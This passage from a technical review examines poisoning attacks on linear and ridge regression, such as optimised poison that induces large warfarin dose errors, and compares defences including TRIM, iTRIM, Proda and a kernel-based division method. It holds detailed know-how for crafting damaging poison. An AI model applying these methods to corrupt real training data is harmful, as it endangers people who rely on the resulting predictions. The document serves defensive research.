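A different starting point can give the attacker a much worse result. A poisoned sample at (0.2, 1) makes the line steeper, with w = 1.063. Gradient ascent moves it right only as far as (0.458, 1), where the slope peaks at 1.092. This is a local optimum, where any small move reduces the damage, so the attack stops with a validation MSE of 0.0021, about a tenth of the MSE with the poisoned sample at (1, 0). An exact copy of a clean sample wouldn't move, because w would still be 1, where the validation error is lowest and its gradient is zero.

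Jagielski and colleagues started the attack with labels set to either 1 − y (inverse flipping) or 1 − y rounded (boundary flipping). They then moved either the features alone or the features and labels together. For W they used either the error on a separate validation set or the error on the clean training samples plus the regularisation penalty. The second option saves the attacker from collecting more data. These choices give eight versions of the attack. Their baseline, adapted from an earlier attack on classifiers, uses inverse flipping, moves only the features and uses the training error for W.

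### Results on doses, loans and houses

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attacks on three public datasets, used to predict warfarin doses, house prices and interest rates on peer-to-peer loans. After they turned categories into yes-or-no features, the datasets had 167, 275 and 89 features respectively. They took 1,400 records from each dataset, trained on a third of them and averaged the results over five runs. The house-price model so had fewer than 500 clean training samples for its 275 features, which probably made it easier to poison.

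They report several versions for lasso. The table gives the MSE at a poisoning rate of 20%, and a dash marks a version they did not list for that dataset.

| Starting labels | What the attacker moves | Error maximised | MSE, houses | MSE, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse flip | Features | Training | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| Boundary flip | Features | Training | 0.172 | 0.033 |
| Inverse flip | Features and labels | Training | 0.052 | 0.029 |
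| Boundary flip | Features and labels | Training | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Inverse flip | Features and labels | Validation | 0.369 | – |
| Boundary flip | Features and labels | Validation | – | 0.038 |

The strongest attack on the house-price model did 6.8 times the damage of the baseline, raising the model's MSE to 0.369. This is worse than always predicting 0.5, which would give an MSE of at most 0.25 because labels run from 0 to 1. The MSE had already reached this level at a poisoning rate of 12%, and more poison did not raise it.

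Jagielski and colleagues conclude that moving labels as well as features works best, but the table only partly supports this. When the attacker maximised training error, moving the labels made little difference on either dataset. The large gain on house prices came when the attacker switched to maximising validation error, and the paper doesn't list the result of that switch with the labels fixed. Maximising validation error produced the strongest attack on two of the three lasso models but only one of the three ridge models. Anyone using this attack to test a defence should therefore run all eight versions and report the most damaging.

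The loan data were harder to poison. Jagielski and colleagues suggest this is because the data do not follow a linear relation. The clean model already fits the data badly, and the clean samples are spread so widely that an attacker has less room to place poison far from them.

Optimising the attack on house-price data took 337 seconds for ridge and 408 for lasso, using several processors. On loan data, lasso took 160 seconds. *The Hammer and the Nut*, a study of poisoned classifiers, argues that such compute-intensive bilevel optimisation is unnecessary when the target model is linear. A tester can run fast attacks such as StatP first, then use optimised attacks only on the defences that withstand the fast ones.

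On the warfarin data, a poisoning rate of 20% changed the predicted dose for half of the patients by at least 139% with lasso and 151% with ridge. Unless the model predicts negative doses, changes above 100% are all overdoses. The attack maximises the error without accounting for detection, and a clinic would probably notice these overdoses quickly.

### Nopt and the error of the poison itself

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, changed the attacker's objective. Their attack, Nopt, maximises

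E = | L(D_tr ∪ Dₚ) / L(D_tr) − N/n |

where N is the number of all training samples and n the number of clean ones. If the poisoned samples resembled the clean ones, the total loss would grow in proportion to the number of samples and E would be zero. Wen and colleagues describe the key difference from the earlier attack as optimising each new poisoned sample on a dataset that includes the previous ones. Both attacks retrain the model on the earlier poison, however. What Nopt changes is that the attacker also counts the model's error on the poisoned samples.

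With 20% poison, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the earlier attack in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four linear models. For ridge regression, the MSE rose from 0.07 to 0.10 on house prices, from 0.043 to 0.095 on loans, from 0.134 to 0.145 on warfarin doses, and from 0.036 to 0.15 on bicycle hire.

These gains may not mean that Nopt does more harm to predictions. Wen and colleagues attribute them to the attack's effect on the MSE "on the training data set", which contains the poison. In the example of the line through the origin, a poisoned sample at (1, 0) raises the sum of squared errors over all eleven training samples from 0 to 0.714. A poisoned sample at (0, 1) raises it to 1, the maximum for any single sample within the permitted range. An attacker who counts the poison's own error would therefore choose (0, 1), but that sample is harmless. The line must pass through the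 origin, so w stays at 1 and predictions for clean samples don't change.

Wen and colleagues list the same errors for undefended models twice, once as the results of three different models at 20% poison and once as the results of lasso at 4%, 12% and 20%, so at least one of these tables must be mislabelled. A test on clean samples kept out of training would show whether Nopt is the stronger attack. Nopt was no harder to defend against, since Wen and colleagues' own defence, Proda, left almost identical errors after both attacks.

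### Giving the whole problem to a solver

Gradient ascent improves one poisoned sample at a time and can stop at a poor local optimum. The attacker can instead add the optimality conditions of training to their own problem as equations, which turns two nested problems into one, and use a general-purpose solver on the result. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear regression. One version optimises all the poisoned samples together, and another optimises a portion at a time. The method did more damage than an earlier benchmark attack on two datasets.

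The rewritten problem is equivalent to the original, but it's still hard to solve. The unknown weights multiply the unknown poisoned features, so the problem has many local optima, and Şuvak and colleagues' solver finds only one of them. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) found the true optimum only for toy problems with one poisoned sample and at most two features of each type.

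They also changed how the attack handles categorical features such as a house's neighbourhood, which earlier attacks either left unchanged or treated as ordinary numbers and rounded afterwards. Their method first optimises the numerical features. For each poisoned sample, it then tries the categories with the highest weights and those with the lowest, keeps whichever choice raises the error more, and refits the model. On house prices with 8% poison, this produced a test MSE of 0.0163, compared with 0.0154 for Şuvak and colleagues' method, and computing time rose from about 14 minutes to 19. The gains in test MSE were at most 6% with λ chosen by cross-validation but reached 31% with λ fixed at 0.1, so an attack's strength depends heavily on the regularisation of the model it is tested on.

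A formula is enough when the attacker only wants to change one chosen coefficient. In *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, Li, Lai and Cui (2021) derived the best single poisoned sample for doing this, given a limit on how large that sample can be.

Solvers can also calculate an upper bound on the damage an attack could do. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied a classifier whose training also has a single optimum. Their solver reported both the best attack it found and an upper bound on any attack with the same number of samples. None of their 128 one-hour runs proved an attack optimal. With their new formulation, the upper bound was between 4% and 78% above the best attack that any of their methods found. They propose such bounds as a starting point for defences, because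 a bound covers every attack within the budget, including untried ones.

### Testing with an attacker who knows too much

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the features, the learning algorithm and λ. The last assumption is especially generous to the attacker. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation on unpoisoned data, but a real defender has only the poisoned data to choose it from. According to Costa and colleagues, Carnerero-Cano and others found in 2021 that when a defender using logistic regression relearns λ, it increases with the amount of poison, which partly counteracts the attack. Tests with a fixed λ may therefore overstate the damage.

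Attackers can often do as much damage without the real training data, though. Jagielski and colleagues built optimised poison from a substitute dataset and added it to the real one. In five of six cases, it did between 3% and 78% more damage than poison built from the real training data. In the sixth, ridge regression on house prices, it did less than half as much. Substitutes should rarely beat a near-optimal attack by much, so the result suggests that gradient ascent had often stopped at a local optimum, although five runs are too few to rule out chance. Either way, keeping the training data secret gives a defender little protection if similar data are publicly available.

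Limiting the size of each change is not enough either. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), an attacker who could alter the training data by at most 3% of the magnitude of the label vector still more than doubled a regression model's validation error from 8.48.

Flip and additive poison are not designed to exploit leverage, so a serious test of a defence also needs an optimised attack. But the attacks described here maximise the damage to an undefended model. Their poisoned samples often end up far from the clean data, where a residual-based method may find them easily. An attacker who expected such a defence would accept less damage in exchange for smaller residuals.

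## Keeping the samples with the smallest errors: TRIM, iTRIM and Proda

The most direct way to divide a training set is to keep the samples that the model predicts best and discard the rest. Poison distorts the residuals of any single fit, so TRIM, iTRIM and Proda fit the model repeatedly to different parts of the data. All three look for the group of samples of a chosen size that a single model can fit most closely.

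### Fit, rank, keep, refit

Jagielski and colleagues introduced TRIM in the same study as their optimised attacks. Suppose a training set has N samples, of which n are clean, and the defender knows n but not which samples they are. TRIM tries to solve this problem:

minimise L(D_I, θ) over θ and I, where I picks out exactly n of the N samples

Here L is the ordinary training loss, θ the model's parameters and D_I the samples kept. Statisticians call this least trimmed squares when there is no regularisation penalty.

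Either half of the problem is easy alone. A defender who knew the right samples could fit a model to them in the usual way, and one who knew the right model could rank all the samples by squared residual and keep the n smallest. TRIM alternates between the two:

1. Pick n samples at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the squared residual of all N samples, including those left out of the fit.
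3. Keep the n samples with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Refit the model to those samples, and go back to step 2 unless the loss has stopped falling.

A sample that TRIM discards in one round can return in the next. The alternation is older than TRIM. *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) gives every sample a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to n, and shows that the best weights for a given model are all 0 or 1, so that finding them only takes a sort. (The text assigns weight 1 to the samples with the largest losses, which must be a slip for the smallest.)

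In the eight-label example, six labels are 0 and two are 2, and the defender keeps six. The worst random start has four zeros and both 2s, because any six of the eight labels include at least four zeros. The fitted constant is then 4/6 = 0.667. Each zero has a squared residual of 0.444 and each 2 has one of 1.778, so the next round keeps the six zeros and the constant becomes 0. Another round changes nothing, and TRIM stops.

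### What the proofs cover

Jagielski and colleagues proved that TRIM always stops. Choosing the n samples with the smallest squared residuals can't raise the loss, and neither can refitting, which minimises the loss on those samples. There are finitely many ways to choose n samples, so the loss can't keep falling for ever. The proof limits the number of rounds only by the number of possible choices, which is about 10⁸⁰ for 300 samples from 375, but TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most in their experiments. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) reproduces a separate convergence guarantee, by Bhatia and others, for solving least trimmed squares by alternation.

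Their other theorem limits the error. Write α for the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones, θ\* for the oracle's parameters and θ̂ for the best possible solution of the trimmed problem. If α is below 1, there is a set D′ of (1 − α)n clean samples for which

MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) · L(D_tr, θ\*)

The n clean samples are one of the groups that the defender could keep, so the best group must fit at least as well as the clean data fit the oracle. At most αn members of that group are poisoned, which leaves at least (1 − α)n clean ones. Their total squared error can't exceed the group's total, but it is averaged over fewer samples, so their mean squared error can be up to 1/(1 − α) times the group's, which is the factor in the formula. This factor equals 1.25 at α = 0.2 and 2 at α = 0.5, where a third of all samples are poisoned, and it grows without limit as the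 poisoned share of all samples approaches one half.

The theorem is unusual in assuming nothing about how the attacker made the poison or how the clean data are distributed, but it doesn't bound the model's error on the other αn clean samples. Jagielski and colleagues reason that for small α the clean samples in D′ should be typical of the rest, so a model that fits most clean samples should fit them all. However, the clean samples that TRIM leaves out are the ones the model predicts worst, not a random selection. If 100 of 500 clean records come from an unusual group of patients, the bound at α = 0.2 permits a model that predicts the other 400 well and is badly wrong about those 100.

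### Starts that never recover

The error bound also applies only to the best solution of the trimmed problem, and TRIM may stop at a worse one. For example, suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = wx, and the data are ten clean samples at (0.5, 0.5) and five poisoned ones at (1, 0). The defender correctly sets the number of samples to keep at ten. The best solution keeps the ten clean samples, which gives w = 1 and zero error.

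Suppose the random start contains six clean samples and four poisoned ones. The fitted slope is 1.5/5.5 = 0.273. Each clean sample has a squared residual of 0.132 and each poisoned one 0.074, so TRIM keeps all five poisoned samples and fills the remaining places with clean ones. The refit gives a slope of w = 0.2, which fits the poisoned samples even more closely, and TRIM stops there. This model has a test MSE of 0.16 on new clean samples, compared with 0.11 for a model fitted to all fifteen samples with no defence.

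TRIM finds the right answer if the start contains three poisoned samples or fewer, but 43% of random starts contain four or five. An easy precaution is to run TRIM from several starts and keep the result with the lowest loss, which here is 0 for the right answer and 0.1 for the wrong one. With ten starts, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 4,000. In the tests in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, a random start typically led to a near-optimal solution, which suggests that such failures are uncommon. Failures should become more common as the poison ratio rises. In a synthetic example by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, TRIM began to miss poisoned samples at a ratio of about 24%, although it was given the correct number of samples to discard.

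### TRIM against Huber regression and RANSAC

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on the warfarin, loan and house-price data, using their most damaging optimised attack at poisoning rates up to 20%. They compared it with Huber regression, RANSAC and RONI (reject on negative impact). RONI trains a model with and without each sample and discards the samples that make predictions worse on a small validation set, which may itself contain poison.

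With TRIM, the MSE of ridge and lasso models was at most 1% higher than without poison, and sometimes lower. The other defences did far worse, with an MSE up to 1,295 times TRIM's for Huber regression, 75 times for RANSAC and 71 times for RONI. On house prices, the attack multiplied the MSE of an undefended ridge model by 60. Huber regression made the error of ridge models up to 3.28 times worse than no defence, and RONI made it 18% worse. RANSAC reduced the error but still left it 4.66 times as high as without poison.

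TRIM was also the fastest. On the house price data it took 0.02 seconds on average, against 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for RONI.

In one case, lasso on house prices, the model trained with TRIM had an MSE 6.42% lower than the model trained on unpoisoned data. TRIM may have discarded some badly fitting clean records and kept some harmless poisoned ones in their place. The study measured MSE and running time but not precision or recall, so its results can't confirm this.

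These results are impressive, but Jagielski and colleagues helped TRIM by giving it the exact number of poisoned samples. They also used that number when deciding which RANSAC models to accept, so RANSAC was not at a disadvantage on this point. Huber regression doesn't need the number.

### Guessing how many samples to discard

A defender with a real dataset doesn't know how many samples are poisoned, or whether any are. If the defender in the eight-label example keeps seven samples instead of six, one of the 2s has to stay, and the constant can't fall below 0.286 however many rounds TRIM runs.

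Keeping only five does no harm there, but discarding too much can pull the model towards the most ordinary cases. If one of the six clean labels is 1.2 instead of 0, like the one expensive house in a cheap street, the oracle becomes 0.2. Keeping six samples still gives the oracle, but keeping five discards the 1.2 along with the poison, and the constant drops to 0.

Müller and colleagues added 4% Flip poison to the warfarin, loan and house-price data, ran TRIM with guessed poison rates of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%, and retrained their models on the samples TRIM kept. The test MSE was lowest at the correct guess and rose on both sides of it, because lower guesses left poison in the data and higher ones removed useful clean samples. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues make the same criticism of most defences in this field, and add that a wrong estimate can also damage a model trained on clean data.

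Analysts usually choose a setting like this by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and pick the setting whose model predicts that part best. Müller and colleagues point out that this doesn't work here because the held-back data contains poison too. A setting that leaves poison in the training data may then look good because it helps the model predict the poison in the held-back data.

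### iTRIM and the bend in the loss curve

Müller and colleagues noticed that the training loss shows roughly where to stop raising the guess of how much data is poisoned. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the loss fell steeply to almost zero as they raised the guess from 0 to 4%, then hardly changed. While poisoned samples remain, discarding a few more samples lowers the loss sharply because it removes some very large errors. Once the poisoned samples are gone, TRIM can only discard clean ones, whose errors are small.

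Their method, iTRIM (iterative TRIM), runs TRIM with a series of increasing guesses and records the loss L⁽ⁱ⁾ on the samples kept at each guess i. It chooses the smallest guess for which

|L⁽ⁱ⁾ − L⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾| < t

They set the threshold t to 0.001 and used guesses of 0, 0.028, 0.056, 0.084, 0.112 and 0.14. Each guess is a fraction of the number of clean samples, so a guess of 0.14 means discarding 0.14/1.14 = 12.3% of the data.

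Suppose the true figure is 0.04. The loss drops sharply up to the guess of 0.056, which is the first to remove all the poison, and is then flat. The first small difference is between 0.056 and 0.084, so the rule as printed selects 0.084 and discards 7.7% of the samples when only 3.8% are poisoned. Selecting the earlier guess would discard 5.3%. The published code may select the earlier guess, because when Lin and colleagues ran iTRIM on four unpoisoned datasets, it discarded nothing from two of them. The printed rule needs two guesses to compare, so it should always discard something. On the other two datasets, which record control signals in an electricity grid and the power use of household appliances, iTRIM discarded 652 of 8,800 samples and 377 of 9,800.

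Müller and colleagues compared iTRIM with TRIM on their 26 datasets and seven kinds of model, with Flip poison at levels from 0 to 10%. They gave TRIM a fixed guess of 0.14 for the poison level, reasoning that a cautious defender would rather guess too high than too low. Both defences reduced the damage, and iTRIM did better almost throughout, though its advantage shrank as the poison level rose and the guess became more accurate. The comparison doesn't show how iTRIM would do against TRIM with a reasonably good guess, or how it copes with attacks other than Flip.

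One run of iTRIM took 1.6 minutes on average, using about six processor cores. iTRIM calls TRIM six times, and each call may refit the model up to 20 times. TRIM took only 0.02 seconds in its original experiments, but the iTRIM tests included neural networks, kernel models and up to 10,000 samples. The delay is negligible for anyone who has spent months collecting the data.

### How much poison the threshold can detect

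Müller and colleagues report that thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well on their data, whose labels run from 0 to 1. The right threshold also depends on how far apart the guesses are, because the rule compares differences in loss without dividing by the step size.

Moving up one step of 0.028 discards another 2.7% of the samples kept. If those samples are poisoned and each has a squared error of e², the loss falls by about 0.027 × e². This fall exceeds 0.001 only if e is more than about 0.19, or 19% of the range of labels. If all the poisoned samples lie closer to the fitted model than that, the curve looks flat from the start, and iTRIM stops before removing much.

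By the same arithmetic, one step can lower the MSE by at most 0.027, because no label is further than 1 from a prediction within the permitted range. The upper end of the threshold range, 0.05, is therefore puzzling. Unless the experiments measured the loss on a different scale, the rule would stop at the first comparison whatever the attacker had done. A defender who wants more closely spaced guesses should reduce the threshold in proportion.

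### When the curve has no bend

The bend depends on a gap between the errors of the poisoned samples and those of the clean ones. Noise corruption leaves no such gap, because the errors it causes range from almost zero to large. The table shows the training loss for 1,000 samples, 200 of them poisoned, as a defender discards more of the worst-fitting ones. In one case, the attacker raised half of the poisoned labels by 0.5 and lowered the other half by 0.5. In the other, the attacker added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. For simplicity, the model fits the clean samples perfectly.

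| Samples discarded | Loss, errors of exactly 0.5 | Loss, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.0080 |
| 50 | 0.0395 | 0.0023 |
| 100 | 0.0278 | 0.0006 |
| 150 | 0.0147 | 0.0001 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 0 | 0 |

With equal errors, the loss falls by at least 0.01 at every step until the last poisoned sample is removed, and then it stops falling. With noise, the loss falls mostly in the first step and doesn't change distinctly at 200 samples. A threshold of 0.001 would end the search at 100 or 150 samples, depending on which of the two guesses the code returns, and smaller steps would end it even sooner.

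Lin and colleagues found this in practice. When fewer than half of the samples were poisoned, iTRIM's recall on noise corruption was between 18% and 32%. The shares of data it discarded match guesses spaced 0.02 apart, and with that spacing a threshold of 0.001 stops the search once the remaining errors are below about 0.23. Their description of the attack leaves open whether 0.2 is the standard deviation or the variance of the noise. About 26% of draws from a normal distribution would exceed 0.23 in magnitude if it is the standard deviation, and about 61% if it is the variance, so the measured recall suggests that they meant the standard deviation.

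The noise that iTRIM misses does little damage, but other conditions can hide the bend when the poison is harmful. A model flexible enough to pass through almost every label has a training loss near zero at every guess. A model can also predict many clean samples poorly, for example because it leaves out something that affects the label. The loss then keeps falling after iTRIM has removed the poison, so iTRIM keeps discarding samples. That would explain its false alarms on the grid and household data, which Lin and colleagues found their model did not fully describe.

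A defender can plot the loss against the guess before trusting the automatic rule. A sharp bend is good evidence of a distinct group of badly fitting samples, though an attacker may not have put them there. If the curve slopes gently throughout, the guess that iTRIM returns depends mainly on the threshold.

### Proda: many small groups instead of one large one

TRIM starts from a large random group, which will almost certainly contain some poison. Wen and colleagues designed Proda to start from many small groups instead, so that at least one of them is probably clean:

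1. Draw β groups of γ samples at random and fit a model to each.
2. For each model, find the n samples in the whole training set that it predicts best.
3. Refit the model to those n samples and calculate their MSE.
4. Keep the group of n samples with the lowest MSE.

Each small group is in effect a new start for TRIM, followed by a single round of ranking and refitting. This helps with the line through the origin, where 43% of TRIM's starts failed. One sample is enough to fit that line. Any of the ten clean samples gives w = 1, and the ten samples closest to the resulting line are the clean ones. With eleven groups of one sample each, the chance of never drawing a clean sample is less than 1 in 100,000.

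If a share a of all samples is poisoned, a group of γ samples is free of poison with probability (1 − a)^γ. Wen and colleagues choose β so that the chance of having no clean group is at most 0.00001, which requires

β = log(0.00001) / log(1 − (1 − a)^γ)

At a poison ratio of 0.2, a group of six samples is clean 26% of the time, so Proda needs only 38 groups. A group of 50 is clean about once in 70,000 draws, so Proda needs about 807,000 groups.

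Wen and colleagues set the smallest group size at d + 1, because a linear model with d features and a constant has d + 1 parameters. A model fitted to so few samples overfits them, and in their tests the results became stable only when γ approached d². For the house price data with all 275 features, the minimum size is 276. At a ratio of 0.2, that would require about 6 × 10²⁷ groups, which is too many to compute. Wen and colleagues tested their defence on only the first three to eight features of each dataset, citing computational limits.

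### Proda's gains over TRIM

Proda did not give a more accurate model than TRIM in these tests. With small groups, TRIM's MSE was lower on three of the four datasets and about equal on the fourth. With large groups, the two methods had similar MSEs.

Wen and colleagues claim that Proda is faster than TRIM in the worst case, because Proda's number of groups is fixed in advance, while TRIM could in principle work through every possible choice of n samples. That is only an upper limit from the proof that TRIM stops, and nobody has shown that a real dataset comes near it. TRIM was faster on average, taking 0.021 seconds, against 0.037 for Proda with groups of six and 807 with groups of 50. Wen and colleagues calculated these times from the number of iterations instead of timing the programs. They state a speed of 1,000 iterations per microsecond, but the times they list correspond to 1,000 per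 second.

Proda also needs a guess at the poison ratio, both to set the number of groups and to decide how many samples to keep. Wen and colleagues tested what happens when the guess is wrong. The table gives the MSE of lasso after Proda, using groups of 70, cleaned data poisoned by their own attack, Nopt.

| Data | Unpoisoned | True 4%, guess 4% | True 4%, guess 20% | True 20%, guess 10% | True 20%, guess 20% |
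|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.104 | 0.003 |

Underestimating the poisoning ratio left the models with two to three times the error of the unpoisoned ones, though still less than with no defence. Overestimating it appeared to do no harm and even to lower the error, so Wen and colleagues recommend assuming a ratio at least as high as in any realistic attack, such as 20%.

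This contradicts the finding of Müller and colleagues that high guesses raise the test MSE. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. After Proda, the warfarin model's error was less than a tenth of the error on unpoisoned data, and on bicycle hire the MSE was around 10⁻¹⁹. No model could predict unseen bicycle hire that well. The figures would make sense if they were errors on the samples that Proda kept, because keeping only the best-fitting samples always lowers the error, and keeping fewer lowers it further. If so, they don't show that discarding a fifth of a dataset is safe.

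Wen and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid guessing the poisoning ratio when a model's owner retrains it on new contributions. The owner can treat every new sample as potentially poisoned, which puts an upper limit on the ratio. If 500 new records join 9,500 that the owner already trusts, at most 5% of the data can be poisoned. The true ratio may be lower, and if all the new records are clean, a defender who discards the full 5% will lose 500 clean samples.

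## Choosing the division that makes the two parts predict each other worst

TRIM, iTRIM and Proda score a division by how closely a model fits the samples they keep, so they need a guess at the poison ratio or a threshold to determine when to stop discarding. Lin and colleagues' method instead fits a model to the part presumed clean, measures its mean squared error on the discarded samples, and searches for the division that maximises this error. The defender doesn't have to supply a poison ratio.

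### Scoring a division

Call the samples in the presumed-clean part "kept" and the others "flagged". The method tries to solve this problem:

maximise (1/m) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² over the flagged samples, where f minimises Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖² over the kept samples

Here m is the number of flagged samples. The second term is the usual kernel ridge penalty, in which ‖f‖² grows as the curve gets taller or bends more sharply. Like the optimised attacks, this is a bilevel problem, since each candidate division requires training a model. A model of the clean data should predict harmful poison badly. Lin and colleagues argue that a model of the poison should also predict the clean data badly, but the formula only measures how badly a model trained on the kept samples predicts the flagged ones.

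In the eight-label example, six labels are 0, the two poisoned labels are 2, and the model is a constant fitted without regularisation.

| Flagged samples | Constant fitted to the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both 2s | 0 | 4 |
| One 2 | 0.286 | 2.94 |
| Both 2s and one zero | 0 | 2.67 |
| One zero | 0.571 | 0.33 |
| All six zeros | 2 | 4 |

The true division scores 4, the highest possible score because every label and every average of labels lies between 0 and 2. Missing one of the 2s lowers the score because the missed sample pulls the unflagged part's constant towards the flagged part's. Flagging a zero by mistake also lowers it, because the zero has no error and brings down the average. This second effect lets the method work without a poison ratio. TRIM's loss would not rise with the same mistake, because it would be 0 whether TRIM kept six zeros or five.

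The last row is a problem because a constant fitted to the two poisoned labels misses all six zeros by 2, so the reversed division also scores 4. The score measures how strongly the two parts disagree, but it doesn't identify which is clean. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the names of the two parts could be swapped. Their algorithm returns a model fitted to each part, and they expect that an analyst who examines both models can usually tell them apart easily. That is plausible when the poisoned labels are impossible values, but telling the models apart is harder when every label is within the normal range.

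Regularisation breaks the tie, but it doesn't reliably favour the true division. With a penalty of λc² and λ = 1, the reversed division's constant shrinks from 2 to 1.33 and its score drops to 1.78, while the true division still scores 4. The true division scores higher only because the clean labels are 0, the value the penalty pulls predictions towards. If the six clean labels were 2 and the two poisoned ones 0, the true division would score 2.94 and the reversed one 4.

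### From membership to weights

Lin and colleagues note that finding the best division is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They therefore replace the choice between keeping and flagging with a weight between 0 and 1. Each sample gets an adjustable number vᵢ, which can take any value, and the sigmoid function turns it into a weight:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−T vᵢ))

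The temperature T controls how quickly the weight changes. Lin and colleagues use T = 0.5, so a sample with v = 0 has a weight of 0.5, one with v = 6 has a weight of 0.95, and one with v = −6 has a weight of 0.05. The score becomes a weighted average:

H = Σ (1 − sᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (1 − sᵢ), where f minimises Σ sᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

Both sums now run over all the samples. A sample with a weight of 0.7 counts 70% towards fitting the model and 30% towards testing it. If every weight is 0 or 1, the formula gives the original score.

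This change makes the score a smooth function of the numbers vᵢ, so a program can work out how a small change in any of them would affect it. But the program would still have to retrain the model after each change. Kernel ridge regression removes that difficulty because its solution has a formula. With K as the table of similarities between samples and S as a diagonal matrix holding the weights, the coefficients of the fitted curve are

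α = (SK + λI)⁻¹ S y

This is the ordinary kernel ridge formula with S added. If every weight is 1, S disappears. If a sample's weight is 0, its coefficient is also 0 and the sample has no influence on the curve. If every weight is 0.5, the fit is the same as an ordinary one with λ doubled.

Lin and colleagues substitute this solution into H, so they only have to maximise H over the numbers vᵢ. They do this by gradient ascent, changing all the numbers a little at each step in the direction that raises H fastest. As with the optimised attacks, the search may stop at a local optimum.

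### What moves a sample's weight

Raising a sample's weight changes H in two ways. The sample counts less in the test, and it has more influence on the model. If rᵢ is the sample's residual, the first effect is

(H − rᵢ²) / Σ (1 − sⱼ)

for each unit of weight. If the sample's squared residual is below the current average, taking it out of the test raises that average, so gradient ascent moves the sample towards the kept part. If its squared residual is above the average, the sample moves towards the flagged part. The second effect, through the model, is proportional to rᵢ, because giving more weight to a sample that the curve already passes through doesn't change the curve.

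Lin and colleagues start with every v at 0, which makes every weight 0.5. H is then the mean squared error of a model fitted to all the data. Without a penalty, that model already minimises this error, so a tiny change to the model leaves the error unchanged, and only the first effect remains. The first step therefore depends on how each sample's squared residual compares with the average.

In the eight-label example, the squared residuals start at 0.25 for the zeros and 2.25 for the 2s, with an average of 0.75. The effect on H is (0.75 − 0.25)/4 = 0.125 for each zero and (0.75 − 2.25)/4 = −0.375 for each 2, so gradient ascent raises the weights of the zeros and lowers those of the 2s. The constant then drops towards 0, which further increases the errors on the 2s, and every later step continues in the same direction. Gradient ascent therefore approaches the true division rather than the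 reversed one, although both score 4.

The even start favours the majority because the larger group usually has more influence on the first fit and has smaller residuals. If five of the eight labels were poisoned, the same calculation would flag the three clean ones as poisoned. When half or more of the data is poisoned, Lin and colleagues use ten samples known to be clean to decide which of the two models to trust.

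A minority of the samples can also win if they have high leverage. Take the line through the origin again, with ten clean samples at (0.5, 0.5) and some poisoned ones at (1, 0):

| Poisoned samples | Share of all samples | Starting slope | Squared residual, clean | Squared residual, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.385 | 0.095 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.294 | 0.125 | 0.087 |

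With four poisoned samples, the first step moves the weights in the right direction. With five, all the squared residuals equal the average, so the weights don't change. With six, the poisoned samples' weights rise, the clean samples' weights fall, and gradient ascent ends near the reversed division. That division scores 0.25, because a slope of 0 misses each clean sample by 0.5. The true division would score 1, so the formula ranks the two correctly here, but gradient ascent from equal weights doesn't reach the true division.

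Repeating the run helps TRIM with such data, but here it gives practically the same answer because Lin and colleagues always use the same starting weights. A defender could try a few sets of uneven starting weights and keep the highest-scoring result. That would help with the line, but not with the eight labels, where the true and reversed divisions have the same score.

### Two hundred random cosines

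Computing α requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for each sample. For 8,000 samples, the matrix has 64 million entries, and the program would have to invert a new one at each of several thousand steps. Lin and colleagues avoid this by using random Fourier features. Rahimi and Recht introduced this technique in 2007 in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, where they showed that a fairly short list of random cosines can approximate a kernel.

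Each random feature takes a weighted sum of the sample's original features, adds a random shift and takes the cosine:

zⱼ(x) = √(2/p) cos(ωⱼ·x + bⱼ), for j = 1 to p

The program draws the weights ωⱼ and the shifts bⱼ once, before the search starts. For the kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2γ, and each shift comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. To estimate how similar two samples are, the program multiplies their cosines pair by pair and adds up the products. On average, this sum equals the kernel exactly. It is about 1 when the samples are close together, because their cosines are nearly the same, and close to 0 when they are far apart, because the products are as often negative as positive.

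With Z as the table of random features for all the samples, the fitted values become Zθ, where

θ = (ZᵀSZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀS y

The matrix to invert is now only p × p. Lin and colleagues set p = 200, which reduces the arithmetic in each step by a factor of about 1,500 for 8,000 samples. The problem is now a weighted ridge regression with 200 features, so a defender could use the same formula with a different set of features.

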